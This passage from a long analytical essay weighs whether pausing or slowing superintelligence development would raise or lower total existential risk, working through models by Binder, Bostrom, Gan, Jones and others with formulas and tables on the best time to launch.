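Hurrying produces the better order but raises the total risk slightly, because the lost preparation adds 6 percentage points and the better order removes only 5.3. Slowing all three technologies gives the best result, because it allows time to prepare without letting the others overtake.

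That is an example of differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed long before his recent paper. His 2014 book recommends that people "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and speed up protective ones, especially those that reduce risks from nature or from other technologies. In biology, protective technologies might include better vaccines and systems that detect new pathogens early. McAleese argues that if people slowed every risky technology, they could delay superintelligence without exposing themselves to the risks from other technologies in the meantime.

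Restricting the other dangerous technologies as well would be hard. Governments can trace the chips used for frontier training, but biology laboratories are numerous, much cheaper, and mostly do work that everyone wants. McAleese concedes that countries may not manage the necessary coordination, particularly if relations between the great powers worsen. He thinks delaying AI by an extra year might still lower total existential risk, because superintelligence is probably the largest of the transition risks. But he wouldn't extend this reasoning to a delay of centuries, because at some point another year of alignment research would reduce the risk by less than the other technologies added to it.

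The arrival dates also depend on one another, though the argument from order assumes they don't. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists new bioweapons and drone swarms among the dangers that very rapid AI progress could bring. It warns that some problems would arise too early to leave to an aligned superintelligence. If AI greatly speeds up biology and nanotechnology, developing it first would bring the other transitions closer. A pause on frontier AI would then delay those transitions too, and they might still not arrive before superintelligence.

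Estimates of how much superintelligence would reduce other risks should exclude reductions that people could achieve without it. If vaccines, treaties and better laboratory security would have halved the risk from biotechnology anyway, superintelligence could remove only the remaining half. Surviving an earlier transition might also leave institutions better prepared for the next, although that would not justify choosing to face an extinction risk.

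For these reasons, McAleese does not consider either hurrying or slowing AI "robustly positive", his term for actions that are very likely to help across a wide range of possible futures. Hurrying could leave too little time for alignment, while slowing could let other dangers build up or create a compute overhang that many groups could exploit. He would first put effort into things that help in either case, such as alignment research, biosafety and peaceful relations between states. His position is close to the claim that nobody knows whether slowing AI would raise or lower overall risk, though he believes better estimates of the risks could settle the question.

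### What advocates of a pause answer

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the choice between "now or never". In their view, people can have the benefits of superintelligence later if they take the time to build it properly, whereas rushing destroys the benefits along with everyone who hoped to enjoy them. In the meantime, ordinary medical research can continue, with help from narrow AI. They mention gene therapy and cancer vaccines, and recommend that dying people have their brains preserved in case future medicine can revive them. (Nobody has yet revived a preserved human brain, so this last suggestion is itself a gamble.)

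Their reply is mainly about illness and ageing, and it works less well for existential risks. A cure that comes twenty years late still helps everyone alive by then, but protection against an engineered pandemic is useless if the pandemic has already ended humanity. So a pause only postpones the benefits if humanity survives the wait, and the total-risk objection is that it might not.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger answer. They think a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, in which case it would protect nobody from pandemics or war. Suppose a thirty-year halt would reduce the chance of an AI disaster from 95 per cent to 50 per cent. At a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the halt would add about 3 percentage points of other risk, far less than the fall in AI risk. On these estimates, the halt would be worthwhile even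 if the background risk were ten times as high. They therefore disagree with Cowen mostly about how dangerous AI is and how much waiting would help.

Other advocates have answered the objection. When Grace argued for slowing AI in 2022, her list of likely objections included whether humanity should never build powerful AI "and die when the Earth is eaten by the sun". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote his essay in a personal capacity, has made one of the fullest comparisons of the risks by a supporter of restraint. He treats civilisation somewhat like Bostrom's patient with heart disease, who runs a risk every year he waits. He still concludes that several years of delay would probably be worth it if the delay was well run and people gave proper weight to future generations.

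Carlsmith also thinks the years just after a safe superintelligence arrives could still be dangerous, even if it eventually made civilisation much more secure. If so, a pause would delay less protection than the simple version of the objection implies. His biggest doubt about his own conclusion is that other existential risks might be much worse by the time of the pause.

He criticizes both sides. Some advocates, he says, talk as if restraint would be worthwhile even for an AI risk of 1 per cent or less, without asking how quickly the delay would reduce it. Others want something like a formal proof of safety before anyone resumes, although the background risk continues while they wait. Opponents often don't say what should happen if humanity can survive only by slowing down. Their position for that case amounts to "our plan is to die" if they admit that it is a realistic possibility and still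 reject every form of restraint.

### Whether the objection fits the proposals

Scott Alexander has argued against a related plan, the unilateral pause, in which one company stops without waiting for its rivals. Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander's arguments fail against better versions of the plan. In these, the company stops capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its pause doesn't persuade others to join. If such a pause failed, it would probably be short, so it would add little background risk.

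The total-risk objection also has little force against the milder proposals of 2026. Amodei hopes to gain only a year or two, which would add little background risk, and Anthropic's two-week wait would hardly affect the chance of a pandemic. The objection would matter more if a new weapon were about to appear and only superintelligence could counter it.

The objection fits the proposed bans much better. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by a signatory, reproduces the October 2025 statement, which cites the "health and prosperity" that innovative AI tools may bring and then lists dangers of superintelligence, such as people losing their economic role or their power. Its two conditions for lifting the prohibition, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, both concern superintelligence itself, as does the consensus that MIRI asks for.

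Suppose ten years into such a ban, scientists put the risk from superintelligence at 5 per cent and the risk of an engineered plague ending humanity in the next decade at 20 per cent. If an aligned superintelligence could prevent the plague, going ahead would be much safer than waiting. The public might well want to lift the ban, but it would remain under the statement's terms because the scientists could not honestly call a 5 per cent risk safe. Even Barnett and Scher's wider comparison leaves out risks unrelated to AI.

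Several advocates of a pause have considered the other existential risks, though critics say none have. The critics are right that the best-known calls for a ban make no provision for those risks. Bostrom notices a similar gap in the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, which has no time limit even though they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

Carlsmith suggests that regulators set a safety standard for each new level of AI capability, instead of imposing one long pause until somebody solves the alignment problem. They would keep reviewing the advantages and disadvantages of moving to the next level, and could change the standard if, say, unapproved projects were catching up. Regulators working this way could also take account of a growing threat from biology.

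The flexibility could be abused. A government that wanted to resume the race could exaggerate the threat from a pandemic or a foreign rival, and nobody could easily prove it wrong, because estimates of these risks are so uncertain. A fixed condition is harder to manipulate, which may be why campaigners prefer one.

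## How long it would be worth waiting

If waiting makes superintelligence safer, and a safe superintelligence would protect people from other dangers, then delay lowers total existential risk at first but eventually raises it. Binder's 2021 model finds the turning point. It assumes that people can launch a superintelligence in any year they choose, and that the launch either makes humanity permanently safe or ends it. Until then, humanity faces the usual background risk. The only aim is to reach safety, however long that takes.

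### The rule for launching

Let *b* be the background risk per year, S(t) the chance that humanity survives until year *t*, and p(t) the chance that a launch in year *t* goes well. A good outcome requires both survival and a successful launch, so its probability is

V(t) = S(t) × p(t), where S(t) = e⁻ᵇᵗ

Waiting lowers S and raises p. Writing p′ for the yearly increase in p, the effect of waiting a little longer is

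V′(t) = S(t) × [p′(t) − b × p(t)]

This is positive as long as p′/p is greater than *b*, so the best time to launch is when

p′(t)/p(t) = b

People should keep waiting as long as a year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than that year's background risk lowers it. The comparison has to be proportional because a gain of one percentage point makes less difference when the chance is already high. Raising the chance from 50 to 51 per cent is a 2 per cent improvement, while raising it from 98 to 99 per cent is an improvement of only about 1 per cent.

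To get a date from the rule, we need to know how fast launches become safer. Suppose the launch risk, r = 1 − p, falls at a steady rate *k*, so that r(t) = r(0) × e⁻ᵏᵗ. Then p′ is k × r, and the rule becomes k × r = b × (1 − r), which gives

r = b/(b + k)

Binder tries a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year and a launch risk that falls by 10 per cent a year. It is then best to launch when the launch risk has fallen to 0.001/0.101, or about 1 per cent. If the launch risk starts at 20 per cent, it has to fall by a factor of about 20, which takes ln(20.2)/0.1, or 30 years. Humanity has a 97 per cent chance of surviving those years and a 99 per cent chance of a successful launch at the end, so the chance of a good outcome is 96 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for launching at once.

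The table applies the formula to other values, always starting from a launch risk of 20 per cent.

| Background risk per year | Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% | 9 years | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 30 years | 96.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 79 years | 84.0% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 4.8% | 14 years | 88.6% |
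| 0.5% | 1% | 33% | None | 80.0% |

The longest wait in the table comes with slow safety progress, and it gains only four percentage points. If *k* were even lower, below 0.4 per cent with a background risk of 0.1 per cent, launching immediately would be best, because waiting would achieve too little. Bostrom found a similar pattern in his models of individual lifespans, where an early launch is best if safety progress is very fast or very slow, and long delays are best only at rates in between.

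The 1 per cent in Binder's example is the point at which waiting another year would cut the launch risk by a tenth of a percentage point, about as much as the background risk adds. It shouldn't be read as a risk that anybody ought to find tolerable. Suppose that 5 points of the original 20 could never be removed, and only the other 15 shrank by 10 per cent a year. The best time to launch would then be after 28 years, at a risk of 5.9 per cent. A much higher risk would be acceptable because further waiting couldn't reduce it by much.

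Binder also derives a limit on the wait that doesn't depend on *k*. However safe the launch becomes, the chance of a good outcome after *t* years can't exceed S(t), the chance of surviving that long. So if an immediate launch has an 80 per cent chance of success, nobody should wait past the point where S(t) falls to 80 per cent. That takes 223 years at a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year and 45 years at 0.5 per cent. If an immediate launch has only a 5 per cent chance of success, the limit at 0.1 per cent is about 3,000 years. A ban lasting several decades is well within all of these limits except the 45-year one.

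### The price of a five-year pause

Governments are more likely to debate a pause of a few years than the ideal launch date, and the same model can be used to evaluate such a pause. This example again starts with a launch risk of 20 per cent and a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and the launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year.

1. After five years the launch risk is 20% × e⁻⁰·⁵, or 12.1 per cent, so a launch has an 87.9 per cent chance of success.
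2. The chance of surviving the five years is e⁻⁰·⁰⁰⁵, or 99.5 per cent.
3. The chance of a good outcome is 0.879 × 0.995, or 87.4 per cent, compared with 80 per cent without the pause.

Suppose the pause itself has a chance *x* of causing an existential catastrophe, perhaps through a war over enforcement. The pause is still worthwhile if (1 − *x*) × 0.874 is greater than 0.80, so *x* must be below about 8.5 per cent.

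If the launch risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, it is still 19.0 per cent after five years. The chance of a good outcome rises to just 80.6 per cent, and the pause is worthwhile only if *x* is below about 0.7 per cent.

| Background risk per year | Yearly fall in launch risk | Good outcome after the pause | Most risk the pause could add and still be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 87.4% | 8.5% |
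| 0.1% | 1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 85.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 79.0% | None, since the pause already does harm |

In this example, the rate of safety progress, *k*, matters far more than the background risk. Raising the background risk fivefold lowers the tolerable side effects from 8.5 to 6.7 per cent, while cutting *k* by a factor of ten lowers them to 0.7 per cent. Critics of a pause who emphasise war and pandemics may therefore have a stronger argument if they say that a pause would bring little safety progress.

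A pause could also make the eventual launch more dangerous, for instance by creating a compute overhang. With *k* at 10 per cent, this added danger would have to raise the launch risk from 12.1 per cent back to 19.6 per cent to cancel the pause's benefit. With *k* at 1 per cent, a rise from 19.0 to 19.6 per cent would be enough.

A government could decide whether to pause even though nobody knows *k*. If it thought the two rates equally likely, it would average the 87.4 and 80.6 per cent chances of a good outcome to get 84 per cent. The pause would then be worthwhile if it added less than about 4.8 per cent of other risk. The government would also learn something about *k* during the five years, and could end the pause early if safety research was making no progress.

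### One percentage point a year

McAleese made the best-known attempt to estimate the numbers. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He thought the chance would have been at least 90 per cent without any alignment work, but some had been done. He also thought it had to be well above Ord's estimate of 10 per cent for the century, because Ord was assuming a great deal of further work. McAleese guessed that the alignment problem would take about 50 years to solve, so each year of waiting would reduce the risk by about one percentage point.

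He compared this with the risks that build up steadily: asteroids and other natural causes, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics. Using Ord's figures, he put their total at about 0.003 per cent a year, roughly 1/300 of the yearly gain from alignment research. He wrote that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

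New technologies are a bigger problem for the case for waiting. Ord gives a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe this century from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human causes and 1 in 50 from other human causes. If they are independent, the combined risk is 1 − (29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50), or about 8 per cent. McAleese notes that this is close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI. But if the 8 per cent is spread evenly over the century, a one-year delay exposes people to a risk of only about 0.09 per cent. One percentage point is still eleven times as large.

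McAleese would speed up AI only if each year without superintelligence added more than about one percentage point of other risk. Binder's rule favours waiting even more at the start. Raising the chance of success from 50 to 51 per cent is a 2 per cent improvement, so waiting would do harm only if the background risk exceeded 2 per cent a year. The two thresholds differ because half of the futures lost to a pandemic would have been lost at the launch of superintelligence anyway. If the chance of success rises in a straight line, as McAleese assumes, Binder's rule favours waiting the full 50 years, which would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50 to about 95 per cent.

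All this depends on the figure of one point, which McAleese did not measure. He expected alignment research to have diminishing returns, but he also expected more researchers to join the field and their work to become more relevant as superintelligence approached. He guessed that these effects together would make progress roughly linear. He argued that an estimate within a factor of ten would be accurate enough, because existential risks differ by several factors of ten.

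The yearly risk from asteroids and nuclear war is well below the yearly reduction in AI risk that McAleese assumed waiting would bring. Including the new technologies brings the background risk to 0.09 per cent a year, and waiting would still be better than an immediate launch unless the yearly gain fell below about a twentieth of what he assumed. If the danger from those technologies were all concentrated in the next decade, however, the background risk would be nearly 0.9 per cent a year, and waiting would stop being worthwhile if the gain fell below about half of what he assumed.

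### When a successful launch leaves other risks in place

Both models assume that a successful launch ends all other existential risk. If it removes only a fraction *f* of the background risk, people face the rest whether they launch early or late. The rest therefore doesn't affect when to launch, and the formula holds with f × b in place of *b*. If superintelligence would remove half of a 0.1 per cent yearly risk, the best wait with an initial launch risk of 20 per cent grows from 30 years to 37. Doubts about how much superintelligence would protect people are therefore a reason to wait longer, provided that waiting makes the launch safer.

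### When the risks change during the wait

The background risk won't stay constant either. Suppose a new weapon will appear in ten years, with a one-off risk of ending humanity that only a superintelligence could prevent. In Binder's example, people could launch the superintelligence just before the weapon appeared, when the launch risk had fallen to 7.4 per cent, and have a 91.7 per cent chance of a good outcome. This would be better than facing the weapon and launching after 30 years as planned if the weapon had more than about a 4.5 per cent chance of ending humanity.

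AI that already exists is another danger during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the hazard of running a model from the hazard of building a stronger one. A pause on development stops only the second. Another month is worth having if

m × A > w

where *m* is the share of later danger that a month of safety research removes, *A* is the danger still ahead and *w* is the danger of running the current model for that month.

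Gan takes most of the numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In it, companies need 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, and the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent. A month of safety research removes about 8 per cent of all later danger. At the start, when the current model is still fairly safe, a month's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 per cent. The benefit shrinks as the models improve. After nearly 16 months, a pause does more harm than good, because the current model has become dangerous and there is little left to protect.

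The numbers come from the forecasters' judgement and from Gan's way of fitting a model to it, so they are no evidence that a month is worth three points. The model's structure is more useful, because it suggests that a late pause should cover the use of the strongest models as well as their development, as Barnett and Scher's Halt would.

An earlier pause isn't always better, because *k* may also rise during development if stronger models are better at helping with safety research or more informative to study. Gan compares starting dates for a single 12-month pause in which the computing power freed from research goes to safety. If safety research is equally productive throughout, starting at once is best and brings the risk down to 15 per cent. If it instead becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn from the first models doesn't carry over to the last,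 the best time to start is after nine months. That leaves a 27 per cent risk, compared with 30 per cent for starting immediately, which is a small gain given that development moves nine months closer to the danger before the pause.

### When somebody else can launch first

No one person or government chooses the launch date. Suppose that during the wait there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a secret project launches its own superintelligence, with even odds of catastrophe. Adding this to Binder's example brings the best launch forward from 30 years to about 8, at a risk of 9 per cent instead of 1. The careful developers would accept the higher risk because theirs is still safer than the launch they are trying to pre-empt. (They might also believe this when it wasn't true, as every competitor in a race can.)

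A rival can also impose a deadline. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped, so the leaders in Gan's scenario have at most 30 months instead of 18. Gan then asks whether that is long enough to keep the danger below a limit of roughly 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies. Without safety research, just running the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the companies devoted all their computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the whole reduction would take about 17 months. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule could meet both the limit and the deadline.

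Binder also notes that a government that fears nuclear attack, or a company that fears bankruptcy, cares about its own survival as well as humanity's. Its private *b* is therefore higher, so it will launch at a higher risk. With a private *b* of 1 per cent a year and *k* at 10 per cent, it would go ahead at a launch risk of 9 per cent, when humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1 per cent. Binder concludes that publishing a new safety technique might increase existential risk, if the technique made a launch safe enough to tempt such a government but not safe enough for everyone else.

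### Economic growth and the chance of survival

Economists have studied the broader question of whether slower technological progress would make humanity safer. In a 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner argued that we may be living in a "time of perils", with the technology to destroy ourselves but not yet the wealth to spend much on safety. Faster growth would increase the danger at first but improve humanity's long-run chances by getting it through this period sooner. He added that if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less, a catastrophe may be unavoidable.

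In the later model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the yearly danger depends on the level of technology. Total risk is the danger at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all the levels. Moving faster shortens the time at every level and so lowers total risk, unless the danger never falls towards zero, in which case a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Wealth strengthens the effect, because richer people give up less that matters to them when they pay for safety.

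The gains can be small. In one of their examples, where the danger is 0.1 per cent a year and rising, jumping ten years ahead along its technological path raises a society's chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from roughly 65 per cent. In the newest version of their paper, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

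The model is about speeding up all technology together, so it doesn't directly apply to pausing AI alone. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the acceleration reduces the chance of survival to zero. They also say their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies. And they get a different answer when the danger comes from introducing a technology, as it mostly does with superintelligence. If each introduction is equally risky whether it comes early or late, speed makes no difference. If hurrying makes it riskier, which Binder models with *k*, slowing down helps, unless faster progress also leads people to spend enough more on safety to offset the added risk.

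In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs the economic growth AI could bring against the risk of human extinction. In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, and each year of use carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk is therefore ten, and people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption. If the annual risk were 2 per cent, the ratio would be five, already below six, so people should never start using AI.

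At an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, the answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure by γ (gamma). When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount to their welfare. The best choice is then to use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, welfare cannot rise above a fixed limit, however much a person consumes, and the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent.

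A second model asks how large a one-off risk of extinction would be worth taking to have AI permanently:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and death rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds much the same when the risk builds up gradually. If γ is above 1, a planner tolerates very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth. Longer lives justify much bigger gambles in Jones's model, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

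Jones compares using AI with not using it, and only mentions that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds a pause to the model, during which the yearly risk of using AI falls by 10 or 20 per cent a year. In the original results, a pause was worthwhile only if safety improved fast and either extra consumption kept much of its value or the planner cared a lot about the distant future. In August 2025 Houlden reported that an error in the code had hidden better solutions. In the corrected version, pauses are worthwhile in more cases.

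Binder's example also has launch risk falling by 10 per cent a year, yet the recommended wait is 30 years. Much of the difference comes from discounting, which means giving less weight to benefits that arrive later. Houlden points out that a discount rate works in these models just like a yearly risk of extinction. Someone who valued a good outcome 2 per cent less for each year of delay would add 2 percentage points to the 0.1 per cent background risk. They would then launch after less than a year and a half, at a risk of about 17 per cent.

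## Whether people alive now or future generations decide the answer

The only goal in Binder's model is for humanity to reach safety, so the result doesn't account for people who die during the wait. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, which comes to nearly two billion over the 30-year wait in Binder's example. Anyone who thinks those deaths should count will want superintelligence much sooner. At the same rate of safety progress, the best time to launch becomes when the risk from launching has fallen to about 19 per cent, instead of 1 per cent. By comparison, a fivefold rise in the background risk raised that figure only to about 5 per cent, and safety progress ten times slower raised it to about 9 per cent.

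### Ten million years for one percentage point

On the impersonal view, future people matter as much as people alive now, and there could be a great many of them. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, imagined humanity spreading through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10¹³ stars, and if each supported ten billion people, 10²³ could be alive at once. Every second of delay in getting there would then mean that more than ten trillion fewer people ever live.

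Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should simply "minimize existential risk" rather than hurry. If a good future would last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it, whereas extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth 1 per cent of a billion years, or ten million years of delay. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom puts the figure at more than ten million.

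By this arithmetic, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers total existential risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point. The 620 million people who would die in those ten years barely count, because their deaths are a tiny part of what is at stake. But a pause that raised total existential risk by even a thousandth of a point would be a terrible mistake. Someone who holds this view would therefore judge a pause only by its effect on total existential risk, which is the standard set out in the total-risk objection.

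The conclusion holds even if humanity never settles other galaxies. If humanity had only 100,000 years left on Earth, a ten-year delay would still do no more harm than adding a hundredth of a percentage point to existential risk. But the conclusion does require giving the distant future close to full weight. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about six months instead of ten million years.

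### Who counts as existing

On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because of what it does to the people who exist, not because it prevents others from existing. The usual definition also includes people who will exist whether or not there is a pause, but hardly any future people would. A pause would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. Someone born in 2060 after a pause could not claim to be worse off because of it, since they would never have been born without it. Bostrom therefore treats the view as covering only people alive now and those already in the womb.

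In 2003 he noted that extinction would take about 40 years from each living person, a loss he considered similar in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. But if new technology might greatly extend people's lives, a person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. He does this calculation in his 2026 paper.

### Forty years against 1,400

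In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. They have about 40 years left on average, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, new medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, for good. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

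(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The general formula also allows for the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life became twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6 per cent. The number of extra years matters much more. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

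Few supporters of a pause want to give up superintelligence forever, so comparing launching now with never launching does little to help judge their proposals. Gambling on a launch now can be better than never launching and still be much worse than waiting five years.

### When people can wait

Bostrom's next model, like Binder's, assumes that safety work lowers the launch risk *r* at a steady rate *k*. We can find the best time to launch by comparing the gain and loss from waiting one more year, each measured as a fraction of a 1,400-year life.

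- Safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by k × r.
- People live through the year they spend waiting, which is worth m₁, or one year in 1,400.
- A share m₀ of them die during the year and lose their chance at the long life, which costs m₀ × (1 − r).

People should launch when the gains no longer exceed the cost, so k × r + m₁ = m₀ × (1 − r), which gives

r = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

With *k* at 10 per cent a year, this is (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.1), or about 19 per cent.

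Apart from the tiny m₁, this is Binder's formula with a different risk of waiting. Binder counts the 0.1 per cent yearly chance that humanity ends, while Bostrom counts the 2.5 per cent yearly chance that a given person dies. The moral disagreement therefore makes a 25-fold difference to the risk counted against a year's delay. The table compares the results when the launch risk starts at 20 per cent.

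| Yearly fall in launch risk | Impersonal view: launch when risk reaches | Wait | Person-affecting view: launch at any risk below | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 9 years | 4.6% | 3 years |
| 10% | 1.0% | 30 years | 19% | 3 to 4 months |
| 1% | 9.1% | 79 years | 69% | None |

Bostrom gives a wait of eight months for the middle row because his definition of a 10 per cent yearly fall makes safety progress slightly faster. The two views imply launch dates about six years apart when safety work goes quickly. When it goes slowly, one view implies launching at once and the other implies waiting for most of a century.

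The other existential risks hardly matter on the person-affecting view, which puts people alive now first. Adding a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year to the ordinary death rate raises the risk at which it is best to launch advanced AI only from 19 to 20 per cent. A critic of a pause who cites both engineered pandemics and 170,000 deaths a day is therefore making two separate arguments, and the deaths account for nearly all of the case against a pause only on this view.

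Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short wait, though. It gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. The actual rate is about 0.75 per cent of the world's population (170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year), because most people are young enough to survive a pause of several years. Using that rate in the formula lowers the best risk at which to launch from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so if the risk started at 20 per cent, the best time to launch would be after about nine years, when the risk had fallen to roughly 8 per cent. That is still eight times the risk at which Binder would launch, but it allows a substantial pause even if only people alive now count.

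### Impatience and the value of extra centuries

People may also value distant years less. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, 1,400 more years are worth about 33 years at full value, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the one they already expect, rather than 35 times as much, so the highest risk worth taking, if the alternative is never to launch, falls from 97 per cent to 44. In the timing model, discounting adds the discount rate to m₀ + *k* in the formula's denominator, which lowers the best launch risk from 19 per cent to 16.

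In Binder's model, discounting had the opposite effect and led to an earlier launch, because nothing of value happens before the launch and impatience can only count against waiting. In Bostrom's model, people also value the years they live before the launch. If life would be twice as good afterwards, impatient people have more reason to hurry. At the same 3 per cent discount rate, the best level of risk at which to launch then rises to about 26 per cent.

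Extra years may be worth less to somebody who already has centuries of them. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He allows for this by raising the value of a lifespan to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. This lowers the risk at which launching is best from about 26 per cent to between 18 and 22 per cent, depending on the starting risk. The correction is mild, because someone with these preferences would, leaving discounting aside, still accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, which most people would surely refuse.

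Progress against ageing would make a bigger difference. If people became confident that ordinary medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. People alive now would face no more risk of death over those 50 years than they currently face over ten. Supporters of a long pause therefore have a good reason to fund research on ageing, since success would remove much of the case against a long pause.

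### The old and the young

Even if only people alive now count, the best launch date differs from person to person. By the formula, someone with nine years left to live should accept a risk of up to 52 per cent, while someone with sixty years left should accept only up to 14 per cent. Bostrom adds that the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, should launch earlier still.

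Bostrom rejects the argument that a person who reaches seventy has had a full life and that the young have a stronger claim to reach that age, which would favour a longer wait. He does so partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives for more of it.

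### What the living want

In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit objected that living people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another in the paper, and argues that love for children and grandchildren favours a later launch, love for parents and grandparents favours an earlier one, and the two roughly cancel.

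That works for relatives who are already alive, but nothing cancels the wish for humanity to continue after one's death. If each person valued humanity's survival as much as a 1,400-year life of their own, the 97 per cent limit would fall to 49 per cent, and in Bostrom's timing model people should launch at once only if the risk were below about 11 per cent, rather than 19 per cent. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that this wish belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside.

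It is hard to tell how strong the wish is. Another commenter quoted a survey in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Governments plan for nuclear waste that will outlast everyone now alive, but they spend far more on their present citizens.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom thinks most people would dismiss as absurd an offer of life to the age of 1,000 in return for even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. This is a guess, but it fits the Future of Life Institute's poll, in which most Americans wanted scientists to agree on safety first.

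His more important complaint is about consent. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk, and he calls Bostrom's silence on this shockingly elitist. Bostrom told Kulveit that one can work out how a choice would affect people's interests without deciding who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds of an operation and leave the decision to the patient. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't entitle any company to act on the result. Someone dying of cancer could also object that a pause was imposed without their consent.

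Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of preparing an excuse. He says readers will take the paper as a case for speed, and when they object, Bostrom can answer that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom does warn that his models don't by themselves support any policy. But he also states unconditionally that surgery is the right analogy for superintelligence, and he ends with practical advice on timing. Haggstrom feared that the paper would encourage Dario Amodei to press ahead, though Amodei has since called for a slower pace.

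### Killing 97 per cent to save 3

One reader based a thought experiment on the 97 per cent limit. In Bostrom's paper, *x* can also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. The average is 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, compared with 40 without a launch. By the model's measure, this is better than never launching, though almost everyone would call it an atrocity.

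The reader then argued that the original gamble is worse. If 3 per cent of people survive, they can have children and rebuild, but a 97 per cent chance of extinction will probably leave nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore prefer the atrocity to the gamble. The argument also applies to the timing models, which can favour launching at a risk of 30 per cent or more.

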